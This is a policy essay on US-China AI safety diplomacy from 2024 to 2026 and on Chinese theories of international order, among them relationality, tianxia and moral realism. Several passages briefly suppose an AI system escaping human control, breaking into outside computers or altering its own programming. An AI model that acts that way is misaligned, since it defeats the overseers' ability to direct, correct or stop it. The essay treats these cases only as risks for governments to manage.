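# Chinese ideas of international order and the prospects for joint AI safety cooperation

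## Background: US-China talks on AI safety and the question of order

The United States and China have the world's two leading artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and since 2024 their governments have held occasional talks about the dangers of the technology. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse, or a loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a line for warnings about AI incidents. They had also made general statements about human control of weapons, but had announced no limit on what either country may build.

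How much further the US and China could cooperate on AI safety depends on their interests and on the technology. It may also depend on how each side understands international order, the regular pattern of rules, roles and expectations by which states deal with one another. Chinese scholars have written a lot about order, and some of their work fits poorly with the assumptions behind Western arms control.

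### What cooperation could consist of

Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation for a government, because officials can describe what worries them without having to disclose or change anything. Diplomats classify these meetings by who attends. Track one talks are between governments, track two talks are between non-officials such as scientists, retired officers and think-tank researchers, and track 1.5 talks include both officials and non-officials. American and Chinese experts also hold track two talks, which leave a separate record.

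Incident warnings are more demanding because a government that alerts a rival to a stolen model, or to an AI system that has broken into outside computers, admits a failure at home and may reveal what its laboratories can do. A channel for such warnings is a confidence-building measure, a step such as a notification or hotline that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities.

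The two countries could also share testing methods. Before releasing a model, developers check it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The governments could compare how their experts run these checks without sharing the results. This would still carry some risk, because a good test for a dangerous ability partly describes that ability.

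Under common standards, both governments would accept the same requirement, perhaps that no developer may release a model that fails an agreed test. Each would enforce it under its own law and judge its own compliance. Under verified limits, the two sides would accept a specified ceiling, for instance on the computing power used to train a model, and each would let the other check its compliance. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For AI, it could involve access to data centres and laboratories that both countries regard as commercially and militarily sensitive.

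The ordering is rough. A government may give up less by making a formal promise that nobody can check than by providing one frank incident report, even if the promise gets more press coverage.

### The official talks from Geneva to Washington

The first intergovernmental meeting on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in San Francisco. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. The American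 side complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, including export controls on chips. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

Geopolitechs infers from China's choice of its foreign ministry as lead department that Beijing treated the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The inference is plausible, though a foreign ministry would be the natural lead for any first meeting. The two governments also disagreed about who should write the rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, which the United States did not endorse.

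The most specific commitment of the Biden years came six months later, when Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced afterward that both sides had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons." Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The statement sets out a principle but no procedure for either side to check the other. It also doesn't specify how far AI may shape the warnings and options that reach the person who decides.

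For more than a year after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Washington showed little interest in resuming the talks, and chips dominated the agenda instead. The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave mixed messages on American television. Trump said it was hard to talk about guardrails "when we are competing with each other", then added that "we want to have some guardrails." Bessent described a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said the Chinese would talk because they were substantially behind. Four months later, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last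 Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything in May.

The next exchange came through trade officials. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the round took place in New York just before Xi's state visit. The dialogue can only have been the first under the trade mechanism, since the two sides had met in Geneva two years earlier. The change in who ran the talks matters more than whether they were the first. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, whereas the American side in 2026 was led by a treasury secretary who was negotiating over tariffs with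 the same counterparts. This gives AI safety a regular place on a busy agenda, but also exposes it to disputes over trade and chips.

### The two texts of September 2026

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. The Chinese government released a list of eight points on 26 September, which Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the account of the agreement on terminology comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

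| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
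| Term for the technology | the two sides agreed on "super intelligence" | no such agreement listed |

In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. Trump uses "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", a phrase he dislikes, so the two texts probably cover the same subject. The mismatch is still awkward, because the White House announced an agreement on vocabulary and the Chinese government published a text that does not follow it. If the two sides ever draft a rule that applies only to the most capable systems, they will need to define those systems, which neither text does.

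The two texts are similar in substance, and both are modest. They commit the governments to exchange views and open an incident channel, but they include no shared testing, standards or limits. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Outside the eight points, the Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This would be another confidence-building measure, but not one specific to AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthrough in the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level mechanisms as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders'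 personal diplomacy.

Xi's remarks went further than the list. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that the two countries compete over AI but can do more by cooperating, and that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed continued dialogue, joint prevention of malicious use and continued human control of the technology, as Sputnik's Chinese service reported in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). His objection to guarding against each other matters because verification is an organised way for rivals to do that. It may also have been a complaint about chip controls.

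### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Before the third summit of the year, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American hopes, at least, now went beyond the September texts. However, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

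Relations between the two countries were less friendly in the days before the summit. The United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI is the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The same day, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

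Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of that year's APEC summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the strongest claim about the result, reporting that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The guardrails would count as common standards if both governments had to apply them. They are best treated as a reported intention, however, because the phrase does not specify a system, test or threshold, and BigGo Finance is a news aggregator whose account does not fit well with other reporting. It said the leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January 2027. Two days later, a Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,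 Bessent says* (2026) indicated that the truce's fate would be decided at the next summit.

The only named source for the statement on military AI is an American official, Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no *major* military operation should start without a human being involved. Only the first version clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Both go further than the Lima statement, which concerned nuclear weapons alone, but "involved" is a looser word than "control", since it would include an officer who approves a long list of machine-selected targets in a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither government had explained how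 the understanding would work. So far it is, by Bessent's account, a shared principle, with no public means of verification.

It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue planned for November took place. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the talks were still to come on 17 November, and that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scheduled a public discussion for 23 November titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), but its notice does not make clear whether the dialogue had taken place. The governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, officials may have met without publicity, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi expect to meet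 again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### The question of order

Official cooperation so far consists of talks and an agreement in principle on incident warnings. The American side expects shared testing, but common standards have been mentioned only in the press, and verified limits are not on the public agenda. Rivalry alone could explain all of this, without reference to political philosophy. Trump has given that explanation himself, saying that it is hard to accept guardrails in a race one means to win.

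Yet the two governments describe their relationship in different words. The first of the eight Chinese points bases the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The title of the American fact sheet uses "fair and reciprocal", and Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity". The absence of "respect" from the American phrases may not mean much, but respect between states has a long history in Chinese diplomacy, and Chinese theorists have based accounts of order on what states owe one another.

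Qin Yaqing argues that states act according to their relationships, which shape their interests and identities. Zhao Tingyang has revived the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", as a world order that excludes nobody. Yan Xuetong holds that a leading state earns lasting authority by first obeying the moral rules it asks others to follow. A group of scholars in Shanghai argues that states that differ from one another can coexist by taking complementary roles. Beijing's official doctrine is sovereign equality, under which all states have equal legal standing and may not interfere in one another's internal affairs.

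These ideas could lead to different policies. If trust has to grow out of a relationship, demanding inspections at the outset could do damage, and years of talks could be worthwhile even if they seem to achieve nothing. If great powers have special duties, China and the United States might be justified in setting rules for everyone else. A government committed to sovereign equality would find that hard to defend in public. It might also resist foreign inspectors on principle, or accept them only if every party submitted to the same checks. The question is whether these ideas change which forms of cooperation are possible, or whether Chinese officials would make the same choices about AI if these scholars had never written about them.

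## Relationality: the theory that relationships shape interests

Qin Yaqing is a professor at China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing, which trains many of the country's diplomats. He set out a full theory of relationality in Chinese in 2012 and rewrote it in English as a book, *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2018). In it he disputes the assumption, which he finds throughout mainstream Western theory, that a state has interests of its own and then deals with other states to pursue them. Qin argues that a state cannot settle what its interests are until it knows whom it is dealing with.

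If he is right, what China wants from an AI safety agreement could depend on whether it regards the other government as a partner or a rival, even if the proposed text is the same.

### Qin's premises

The theory starts with the claim that the world consists of "ongoing relations" whose members are "actors-in-relations" (Qin 2016, an earlier article with the same title as the book). Qin holds that a state and its relationships exist together and neither comes first, whereas mainstream theories treat states as separate units that have their properties before they interact. Qin and Nordin (2019), in *Relationality and rationality in Confucian and Western traditions of thought*, illustrate Qin's view with the board game go, in which a stone, unlike a chess knight, has no role until a player places it on the board among the others.

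If relationships form a state's identity, they also form its interests, and Qin concludes that a state always shares some interests with others. Qin and Nordin extend this to "deadly enemies" and cite the strategic arms talks that the United States and the Soviet Union kept up during the Cold War. The example supports only a weak version of the claim. Both superpowers wanted to avoid nuclear war, but each could want that without caring about the other's safety.

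Qin takes his method for thinking about relationships from *zhongyong*, the Confucian doctrine of the mean. Its model is yin and yang, opposites that contain something of each other, depend on each other and can turn into each other. A country's strength in exports, for example, contains a weakness, because it makes the country depend on foreign buyers. If they stop spending, the factories that made the country rich become a burden. An analyst using zhongyong can describe the country as both strong and dependent, without having to choose. Qin contrasts this with the dialectic of the German philosopher Hegel, which he reads as treating opposites as naturally in conflict. In zhongyong, the basic state of every relationship is harmony. Qin accepts that conflict happens, but treats it as a departure from that state.

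From these premises Qin derives what he calls the logic of relationality, or "relations select". Before acting, a state weighs its relationships with the others involved, and these determine which action is rational and which norm applies. In an example Qin borrows from the American theorist Alexander Wendt, Washington's nuclear policy toward Britain is very different from its policy toward North Korea. Qin sees no hypocrisy in this, because the relationships differ. Similarly, he argues, a businesswoman would be acting irrationally if she treated her family as she treats her customers. In his theory, states still calculate, but only within a relationship that the parties have already defined.

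Relationships vary in intimacy and importance, and both affect an actor's decisions. Qin and Nordin picture each actor at the centre of a set of circles, with its most intimate partners in the innermost ring, where they have the most influence on its choices. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) puts its own members first, then dialogue partners such as China, Japan and the United States, then everyone else. But a relationship can be important without being intimate. ASEAN may give priority to American demands because the United States is powerful in the region. During the Cold War, the United States regarded its relationship with the Soviet Union as its most important, although Qin and Nordin put the intimacy between the two at less than zero. The relationship between the United States and China today looks similar, with high importance and little intimacy.

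This second dimension makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A state may favour a friend because the two are close, or a hostile great power because it is important. Without a rule for weighing closeness against importance, either choice fits the theory.

### Governing by rules and governing by relationships

Qin argues that most Western writing on international institutions is about rules. In this model, states agree on obligations, an institution monitors them, and observers judge the arrangement by its results. Qin proposes relational governance as a second model. In the chapter *Governance* (2018), he defines it as a process of negotiating arrangements that manage the relationships in a community and so produce order. Governance then applies to the relationship between two states rather than to the separate conduct of each.

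The two models also need different kinds of trust. Researchers in business management, from whom Qin takes the term relational governance, tend to treat trust as an instrument. For example, a supplier trusts a buyer who would lose money by cheating. Qin wants trust that grows as the parties behave well toward each other and come to share an understanding of norms, rather than trust that rests on incentives. His example is a security community, a group of states whose members sincerely believe that they should not settle their disputes by force.

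Suppose a government promises to warn others if one of its AI systems escapes control. Other governments could decide whether to trust the promise by looking at incentives, asking whether they could detect a concealed incident and what the government would lose by concealing it. They could instead look at its past conduct, asking whether it had volunteered bad news before when it had no need to. Judging by conduct takes longer, and a patient deceiver can pass the test, but it may be the only test available where outsiders can't reliably detect incidents, which is still true of much that happens inside an AI laboratory.

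Relational governance also changes what counts as success. According to Qin and Nordin, zhongyong justifies maintaining a process of cooperation as an end in itself, even ahead of immediate, tangible results. They point to ASEAN's "comfort level" norm, under which members go only as far as all of them find comfortable, so that serious disagreements do not break up the talks. They also connect ASEAN's diplomatic routines to *li*, the Confucian term for rites or protocols, through which people learn how to behave toward one another.

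ASEAN is good evidence that states can value a process in this way. It is much weaker evidence that the process restrains them, because a norm that keeps talks from failing can also let members avoid making decisions. ASEAN is also not a very Confucian example, since Vietnam and Singapore have strong Confucian traditions but most members, including Indonesia and the Philippines, do not.

Qin and Nordin's other main example is China's partnerships with more than 80 countries and regional organisations, which they sort into four grades, from "comprehensive strategic partners" down to plain "partners". China may do things for partners of the highest grade that it would not do for those of the lowest. But Qin and Nordin concede that it is not always clear what these labels mean or what effect they have in a given case. The European Union, which they name as a partner of the highest grade, has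 often been in dispute with Beijing.

Qin calls relational governance one model among many and suggests that a synthesis with rule-based governance "may prove more practical and effective." An economic argument by John Shuhe Li, whose cost curves Qin reproduces in the book, helps explain when each might work. Rules are expensive to set up because they need courts, auditors and reliable public information, but once these exist, adding a participant costs little. Relationships need none of these, but getting to know and monitor each new partner takes time. Relationships are therefore cheaper than rules only when the group is small. *The Inevitable and Difficult Transition from Relation-Based To Rule-Based Governance in China* applies similar reasoning to the Chinese economy. It argues that reliance on relationships helped the country grow but may now slow growth and worsen inequality, so rules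 must eventually take over.

Li's reasoning suggests that Washington and Beijing could make some progress on AI through relationships alone, because only two governments are involved. An agreement that had to bind dozens of companies, or many other countries, would involve enough parties that rules would take less effort than relationships.

### Repeated games, relational sociology and guanxi

A sceptic could reply that Western theorists explained this long ago with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one round, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both cheat, each gets 1; if only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating scores higher whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both cheat. But cooperation can last if the game repeats indefinitely and anyone who cheats faces cheating ever after. Let *d*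 be the weight a player gives to each round relative to the one before. Lasting cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so players who care enough about the future can keep cooperating without friendship or trust.

Qin accepts that the expected future matters, but argues that after the first encounter the players are also no longer strangers, and that their relatedness itself makes cooperation more likely. In Qin's version the players' goals change, whereas the standard game keeps their goals fixed and changes only the best way to pursue them. The two accounts should predict different behavior when everyone knows which round is the last. Purely self-interested players will cheat in that round, and since they can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, or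 in any earlier one. Partners who value the relationship might cooperate to the end.

Qin and Nordin's examples do not distinguish between the two accounts. They write that cheating becomes irrational for players who both know each other and expect to meet again, which is what the standard theory predicts. They also cite the informal truces between enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War. The example comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who used it in 1984 to show that repeated encounters can produce cooperation without friendship. Axelrod did observe that the truces led some soldiers to care about the welfare of the men opposite, which comes closer to supporting Qin's claim that relationships shape interests.

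Western scholars also have relational theories. *Towards global relational theorizing* (Nordin, Smith, Bunskoek et al., 2019) describes a family of approaches, including network analysis, feminism and the study of practices, that begin with relations and ask how states and other actors emerge from them. Qin's theory differs from most of these in two ways. He gives the actor and the relationship equal standing, whereas Qin and Nordin read some of the American work as putting relations first, as Zhao Tingyang, the theorist of tianxia, does with his "relational rationality". Qin also assumes that relationships are basically harmonious, a premise that network analysis, for example, does not need.

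*Guanxi* is the ordinary Chinese word for relationships, and it often means personal connections, such as a former classmate who can arrange a job or a permit. Emilian Kavalski, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Chinese Concepts and Relational International Politics* (2017) that the term is better understood as "relationality" in general than as the trading of favours. Qin's theory likewise concerns states and does not depend on whether two officials like each other, but he built it partly from studies of how Chinese people treat family, friends and acquaintances. A state has no family and its leaders change, so Qin needs evidence beyond the comparison with families to show that a bond between governments outlasts the people who formed it.

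### The balance of relationships

Shih Chih-yu, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, has developed a rival version of relationality with several co-authors. *Debating the Chinese School(s) of IR Theory* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum of Chinese and Western scholars, places Shih alongside Qin as a relational theorist, but the two expect different things from relationships. Shih's group calls its theory the balance of relationships, after the older idea of a balance of power, in which states arm or form alliances to offset a stronger rival. In the group's theory, states refrain from pressing their advantages to keep long-term relationships stable, including those with states whose values or strength differ greatly from their own.

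This version doesn't assume universal harmony or require deep trust. A government can restrain itself just because unpredictable relationships are dangerous. The theory also focuses on relationships between pairs of states and largely leaves general rules aside, whereas Qin wants relationships to support the governing of a wider community. It also allows for harsh behaviour, since a state that thinks a partner has broken the terms of their relationship may punish the partner to restore them.

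The European Union's arms embargo on China shows how differently two sides can see such a dispute. European governments imposed it after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and have defended it on human rights grounds, as a principle they would apply to any country. Chinese officials have treated it as a sign that Europe does not regard China as an equal, and as an obstacle to normal relations. A balance-of-relationships theorist would expect China to care about the embargo much more than its effect on arms purchases would explain. The United States and China could see American chip controls in similarly different ways, although the controls also do large material damage.

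For AI, Shih's version suggests bargains in which Washington or Beijing gives something up for the sake of the relationship, without setting a precedent for other countries. Qin's version suggests a longer process that other countries could eventually join.

### Criticisms and Qin's replies

In *Relationalism(s) unpacked*, Stefano Guzzini (2024), a theorist at the European University Institute in Florence, criticizes Qin for using relationality in four ways. Qin treats it as an ontology (an account of what exists), an explanation of how politicians act, a guide for outsiders interpreting Chinese foreign policy, and a strategy with Confucian maxims for good conduct. These uses conflict. For example, an explanation has to account for leaders who behave badly as well as those who follow the maxims. A reader who confuses the two uses may mistake a description of how China ought to act for evidence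 of how it does act.

Guzzini also argues that because Qin wants to help outsiders read Chinese conduct correctly, he builds that conduct back into the theory. As a result, the theory concentrates on what leaders choose and underestimates impersonal domination. It could overlook dependence on imported technology, for example. A country whose AI developers rely on foreign chips is in a weak position even when no foreign official threatens it.

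Qin (2024), in *The Zhongyong Dialectic*, answers that the tensions in his theory appear only if one divides the world into binary opposites. He sees structure and process, or subject and object, as parts of one whole that can turn into each other. He accepts that power relations exist but holds that one-sided power is short-lived. This answer is consistent with his premises, but it will persuade only readers who already accept zhongyong. It also does not specify how long "ephemeral" domination can last, and colonial empires lasted for generations.

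Other critics accuse Qin of cultural essentialism, the belief that a culture has a fixed character that all its members share. In the preface to his book, he suggests that relationality is perhaps to the Chinese what rationality is to Westerners. Qin and Nordin reject the charge, writing that many Chinese scholars use Western theories and that feminist and postcolonial scholars in the West think relationally. Justin Rosenberg, a Marxist theorist at the University of Sussex, replies in the forum edited by Lu and colleagues that Qin still ends up drawing a broad contrast between East and West. He points out that Karl Marx described society as the sum of the relations in which individuals stand, and that Qin's book leaves out Marxism even though it is China's official ideology. In the same forum, Beate Jahn, also of Sussex, asks how far classical thought still shapes Chinese politics after breaks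 such as the Maoist period.

The dispute matters for policy because Qin needs to claim both that relationships guide every state and that relational thinking is especially strong in China, which is hard to reconcile. If the first claim is true, the theory gives no reason to expect China to negotiate differently from the United States. Qin's best example, about British and North Korean nuclear weapons, describes American behaviour, and he adds that "Every state does the same." The second claim needs evidence that Chinese officials think relationally when they deal with foreign governments. Qin could reasonably reply that the difference is one of degree, but an American negotiator would then need to know how large it is, and the theory does not supply that.

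History also complicates the premise of harmony. Barry Buzan of the London School of Economics, writing in the forum, warns against presenting China as an intrinsically peaceful culture, noting that the nineteenth-century Taiping Rebellion alone probably killed more than 30 million people. Because Qin's premise is philosophical, wars cannot refute it outright, but it also cannot serve as evidence that a particular relationship will turn out well.

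Relationships can also be unequal. Nordin and colleagues, including Shih, warn that relational thinking does not by itself show whether a relationship is good or bad, and that it can encourage "unquestioning deference to the powers-that-be". Qin prefers to see power as something partners can share and use to strengthen one another. But under his theory, actors should also give weight to important partners, and a partner is often important because it can do harm. A small country that accepts a great power's AI rules to preserve the relationship may be acting out of fear rather than trust, and the theory offers no clear way to distinguish the two.

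Combining rules and relationships is also difficult when the two conflict. Relationality suggests that the relationship should prevail, since Qin holds that actors can apply a norm only after they know what relationship they are in. In arms-control treaties, by contrast, rivals write down limits and methods of checking so that these will hold when the relationship is bad. Qin could answer that no rule survives a complete breakdown of relations, and states do sometimes abandon treaties. But a rule that lapsed at the first serious quarrel would be of little use for AI safety, because a crisis is when each government would most need to know what the other's systems were doing.

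### Predictions for an AI safety agreement

If Qin's theory is true of Chinese policy, Beijing should want to start talking early and should not regard a meeting without results as a failure. On this view, the 2024 Geneva meeting, which produced no joint statement, would have been worthwhile simply as the start of a process. Beijing would also care about who attends, how often the two sides meet and whether they treat each other with respect, since these help build the relationship.

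If China acts as the theory describes, it would probably resist fixed obligations at first, especially inspections. Qin sees trust as the foundation of cooperation, whereas inspections are usually justified by a lack of trust. Chinese negotiators might therefore offer notifications, visits or joint technical studies for some years before they would discuss a limit on AI training.

The theory also predicts that cooperation on AI will rise and fall with the wider relationship between China and the United States. A quarrel over Taiwan or new chip controls would change what kind of partner the United States was, and therefore China's interest in an agreement, even if the danger from AI stayed the same. China's relationships with third countries could matter too. Qin describes a "relator's dilemma", in which an actor can cooperate with one partner only by letting down another. Beijing would face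 this dilemma if an agreement with Washington restricted the AI systems that China could supply to friendly countries.

Ordinary rivalry would also produce much of this pattern. A country that is behind has reasons to prefer talks to inspections, and any government may suspend cooperation to punish another. The two explanations lead to different predictions when trust improves but little else changes. Qin's theory implies that China would accept closer monitoring after years of good conduct on both sides, even if its laboratories still trailed and detection methods had not improved. If calculation alone drives Chinese policy, China should not accept closer monitoring until the balance of capabilities or the monitoring technology changes. China's record in earlier arms control offers one way to test this.

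Cold War Europe followed something like the sequence Qin's theory would recommend, with years of talks and small steps before intrusive verification, even though Confucianism had little influence there. Guzzini suggests comparing the open-ended diplomacy that Qin favours with the Helsinki process, the talks between the Western and Soviet blocs that led to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Final Act asked governments to announce large military exercises in advance, a modest confidence-building measure. In 1986 the participants agreed in Stockholm to on-site inspections that a host could not refuse. But reaching that agreement took another eleven years, and it came only after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and begun to change Soviet policy.

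## Hierarchy: all under heaven, humane authority and differentiated roles

Qin Yaqing's theory explains why a state treats some partners differently from others, but not which partner should lead. Three other Chinese accounts of order address rank directly: Zhao Tingyang's *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", Yan Xuetong's theory of moral leadership, and the theory of complementary roles developed by Ren Xiao and other scholars in Shanghai. An AI safety agreement would raise the question of who leads early, because one party would have to accept limits or inspectors first.

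### Zhao Tingyang and a world with no outside

Zhao, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, began publishing his theory in Chinese in 2003. In *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (2009), he complains that political thinkers start from the interests of nations and only then ask how nations might get along. He wants to start from the world as a whole. He thinks the United Nations cannot do this. He calls it "an agora without a polis", a public square with no city around it, where governments bargain over national interests and nobody can restrain a superpower.

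Zhao restated the theory's three principles in an exchange with the French philosopher Régis Debray (Zhao and Debray, in *Tianxia*). The first two are a world with no outside and relational rationality. In a world with no outside, every nation belongs to one shared system and none counts as a foreigner. Under relational rationality, a state tries to minimise hostility before it tries to maximise its own gains. Zhao's essay for the Berggruen Institute, *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us From Global Chaos*, adds that people who reason this way are much more averse to risk.

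Confucian improvement, the third principle, is the most precise. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one party gains and nobody loses. Zhao's stricter test, which he described to the sociologist Sari Hanafi (2024) in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, is that one party improves if and only if all the others improve. If two countries each start with a benefit of 2, a move from (2,2) to (4,2) is a Pareto improvement, because the first country gains and the second loses nothing, but it fails Zhao's test. A move to (3,3) passes. The first country could turn (4,2) into (3,3) by transferring one unit to the second.

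A move from (2,2) to (9,2.1) would pass the test, although nearly all the gain goes to one side. The test also gives every party a veto, since a change that helps everyone except one country fails. Zhao therefore needs a way to divide the gains, which the definition does not provide.

He also wants institutions under which each party gains when the other gains and loses when the other loses, so that helping the other side would be each side's best strategy. Some dangers from AI already have this structure, since a system that escaped human control could harm both China and the United States, whichever had built it. But a military advantage from AI for one side is usually a loss for the other.

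Zhao takes his institutional model from the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang about 3,000 years ago. He puts the Zhou at fewer than 70,000 people and the Shang at more than a million, in a region of roughly 1,000 tribes. The Zhou were too few to rule the rest by force, and Zhao argues that their leaders instead designed a system that others would want to join. A central government kept general order, settled disputes, controlled shared resources such as rivers, and could supervise and punish the sub-states. The sub-states ran their own economies and cultures and contributed in proportion to their production and natural resources. People could move to whichever state they liked, and rebellion was legitimate if the central government abused its position.

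The Zhou design also limited the centre's strength. For every six army divisions the centre commanded, large sub-states had three each, medium-sized ones had two and small ones had one. The centre could therefore defeat any single sub-state, but would only match two large ones acting together and would be weaker than three. Zhao thinks this balance kept the centre from becoming oppressive. He concedes that it also brought the system down, because the centre could not cope with the most ambitious sub-states.

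In *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future*, a 2024 interview, Zhao says that his modern version of tianxia replaces the ancient hierarchy and single ruler with a network that has no centre. States would be equal to one another but would rank below the world institution, so Zhao regards sovereignty as an obstacle. A review of his book *All under Heaven* explains that he would keep national sovereignty but let a "world sovereignty" limit it on questions that affect all of humanity.

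Zhao has applied the theory to AI in a long essay, which Jeffrey Ding summarises in *The Bostrom of China*. He treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence. He proposes a technical safeguard, a kind of self-destruct device for any AI system that tries to alter its own programming, and argues that the political solution is a tianxia system. But in the 2024 interview he said that the conditions for tianxia do not yet exist and that the world must wait for further progress in AI and new energy sources such as controlled fusion. If so, dangerous AI might be developed before the institution that is supposed to control it exists.

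### Yan Xuetong and leadership by example

Yan, who directs the Institute of International Relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls his theory moral realism. Like other realists, he holds that states pursue their own interests in a world with no government above them. *Prospects, Promise, and Limitations of Moral Realism* (Yan and Fang, 2024) presents the theory as an improvement on neorealism, the version of realism that explains state behaviour mainly by the distribution of power.

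Yan asks how a rising state can displace a dominant one that is still ahead in wealth, technology, education and military strength. His answer is political leadership. A state's strength determines its interests, but the quality of its leaders determines the strategy it uses to pursue them. Some strategies win more followers than others, and morality is part of the reason. For Yan, the lowest level of morality is strategic credibility, which a state has when others can rely on its word. The New York Journal of Books' review of his 2019 book, *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, quotes the argument that moral action builds credibility, credibility brings authority, and authority increases a state's power.

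Yan distinguishes four types of international leadership. *china's rise and xunist realism*, by the blogger alicemaz, sets them out in a grid according to whether the leading state keeps its word and whether it applies the same principles to everyone.

| Type of leadership | Keeps its word | Applies the same principles to all |
|---|---|---|
| Humane authority | Yes | Yes |
| Hegemony | Yes | No, it has double standards |
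| Tyranny | No | Yes, but it relies on fear |
| Anemocracy | No | No |

Yan uses "anemocracy" to mean erratic leadership without fixed principles. Atalayar's *Morality and bipolarity* cites the United States as the example of hegemony and "Trumpism" as the example of anemocracy. An AI rule would work differently under each type of leadership. A hegemon might keep a promise to report its own serious incidents while excusing an ally that concealed one. Under humane authority, the leading state would expect the same reports from itself, its allies and its rivals.

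Yan thinks the leading state has to bind itself first because smaller states copy what a successful power does and watch its conduct to decide whether to follow it. They will see a rule as a tool against others if the leader exempts itself. Once the leader has obeyed the rule, it can reward states that keep it and punish those that break it without looking like a bully. This is still a hierarchy, since only a very strong state can lead and it has enforcement powers that others lack, but the followers remain independent and can take their support elsewhere.

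One objection is that morality of this kind is only a means to power, so a state that behaves well to win followers may stop when good behaviour no longer attracts them. Yan could reply that this motive is more dependable than virtue, since every leading state wants power. That reply is reasonable as long as other states can see what the leader does, but it is weaker for AI, because a government could honour a limit in public and break it inside a closed laboratory.

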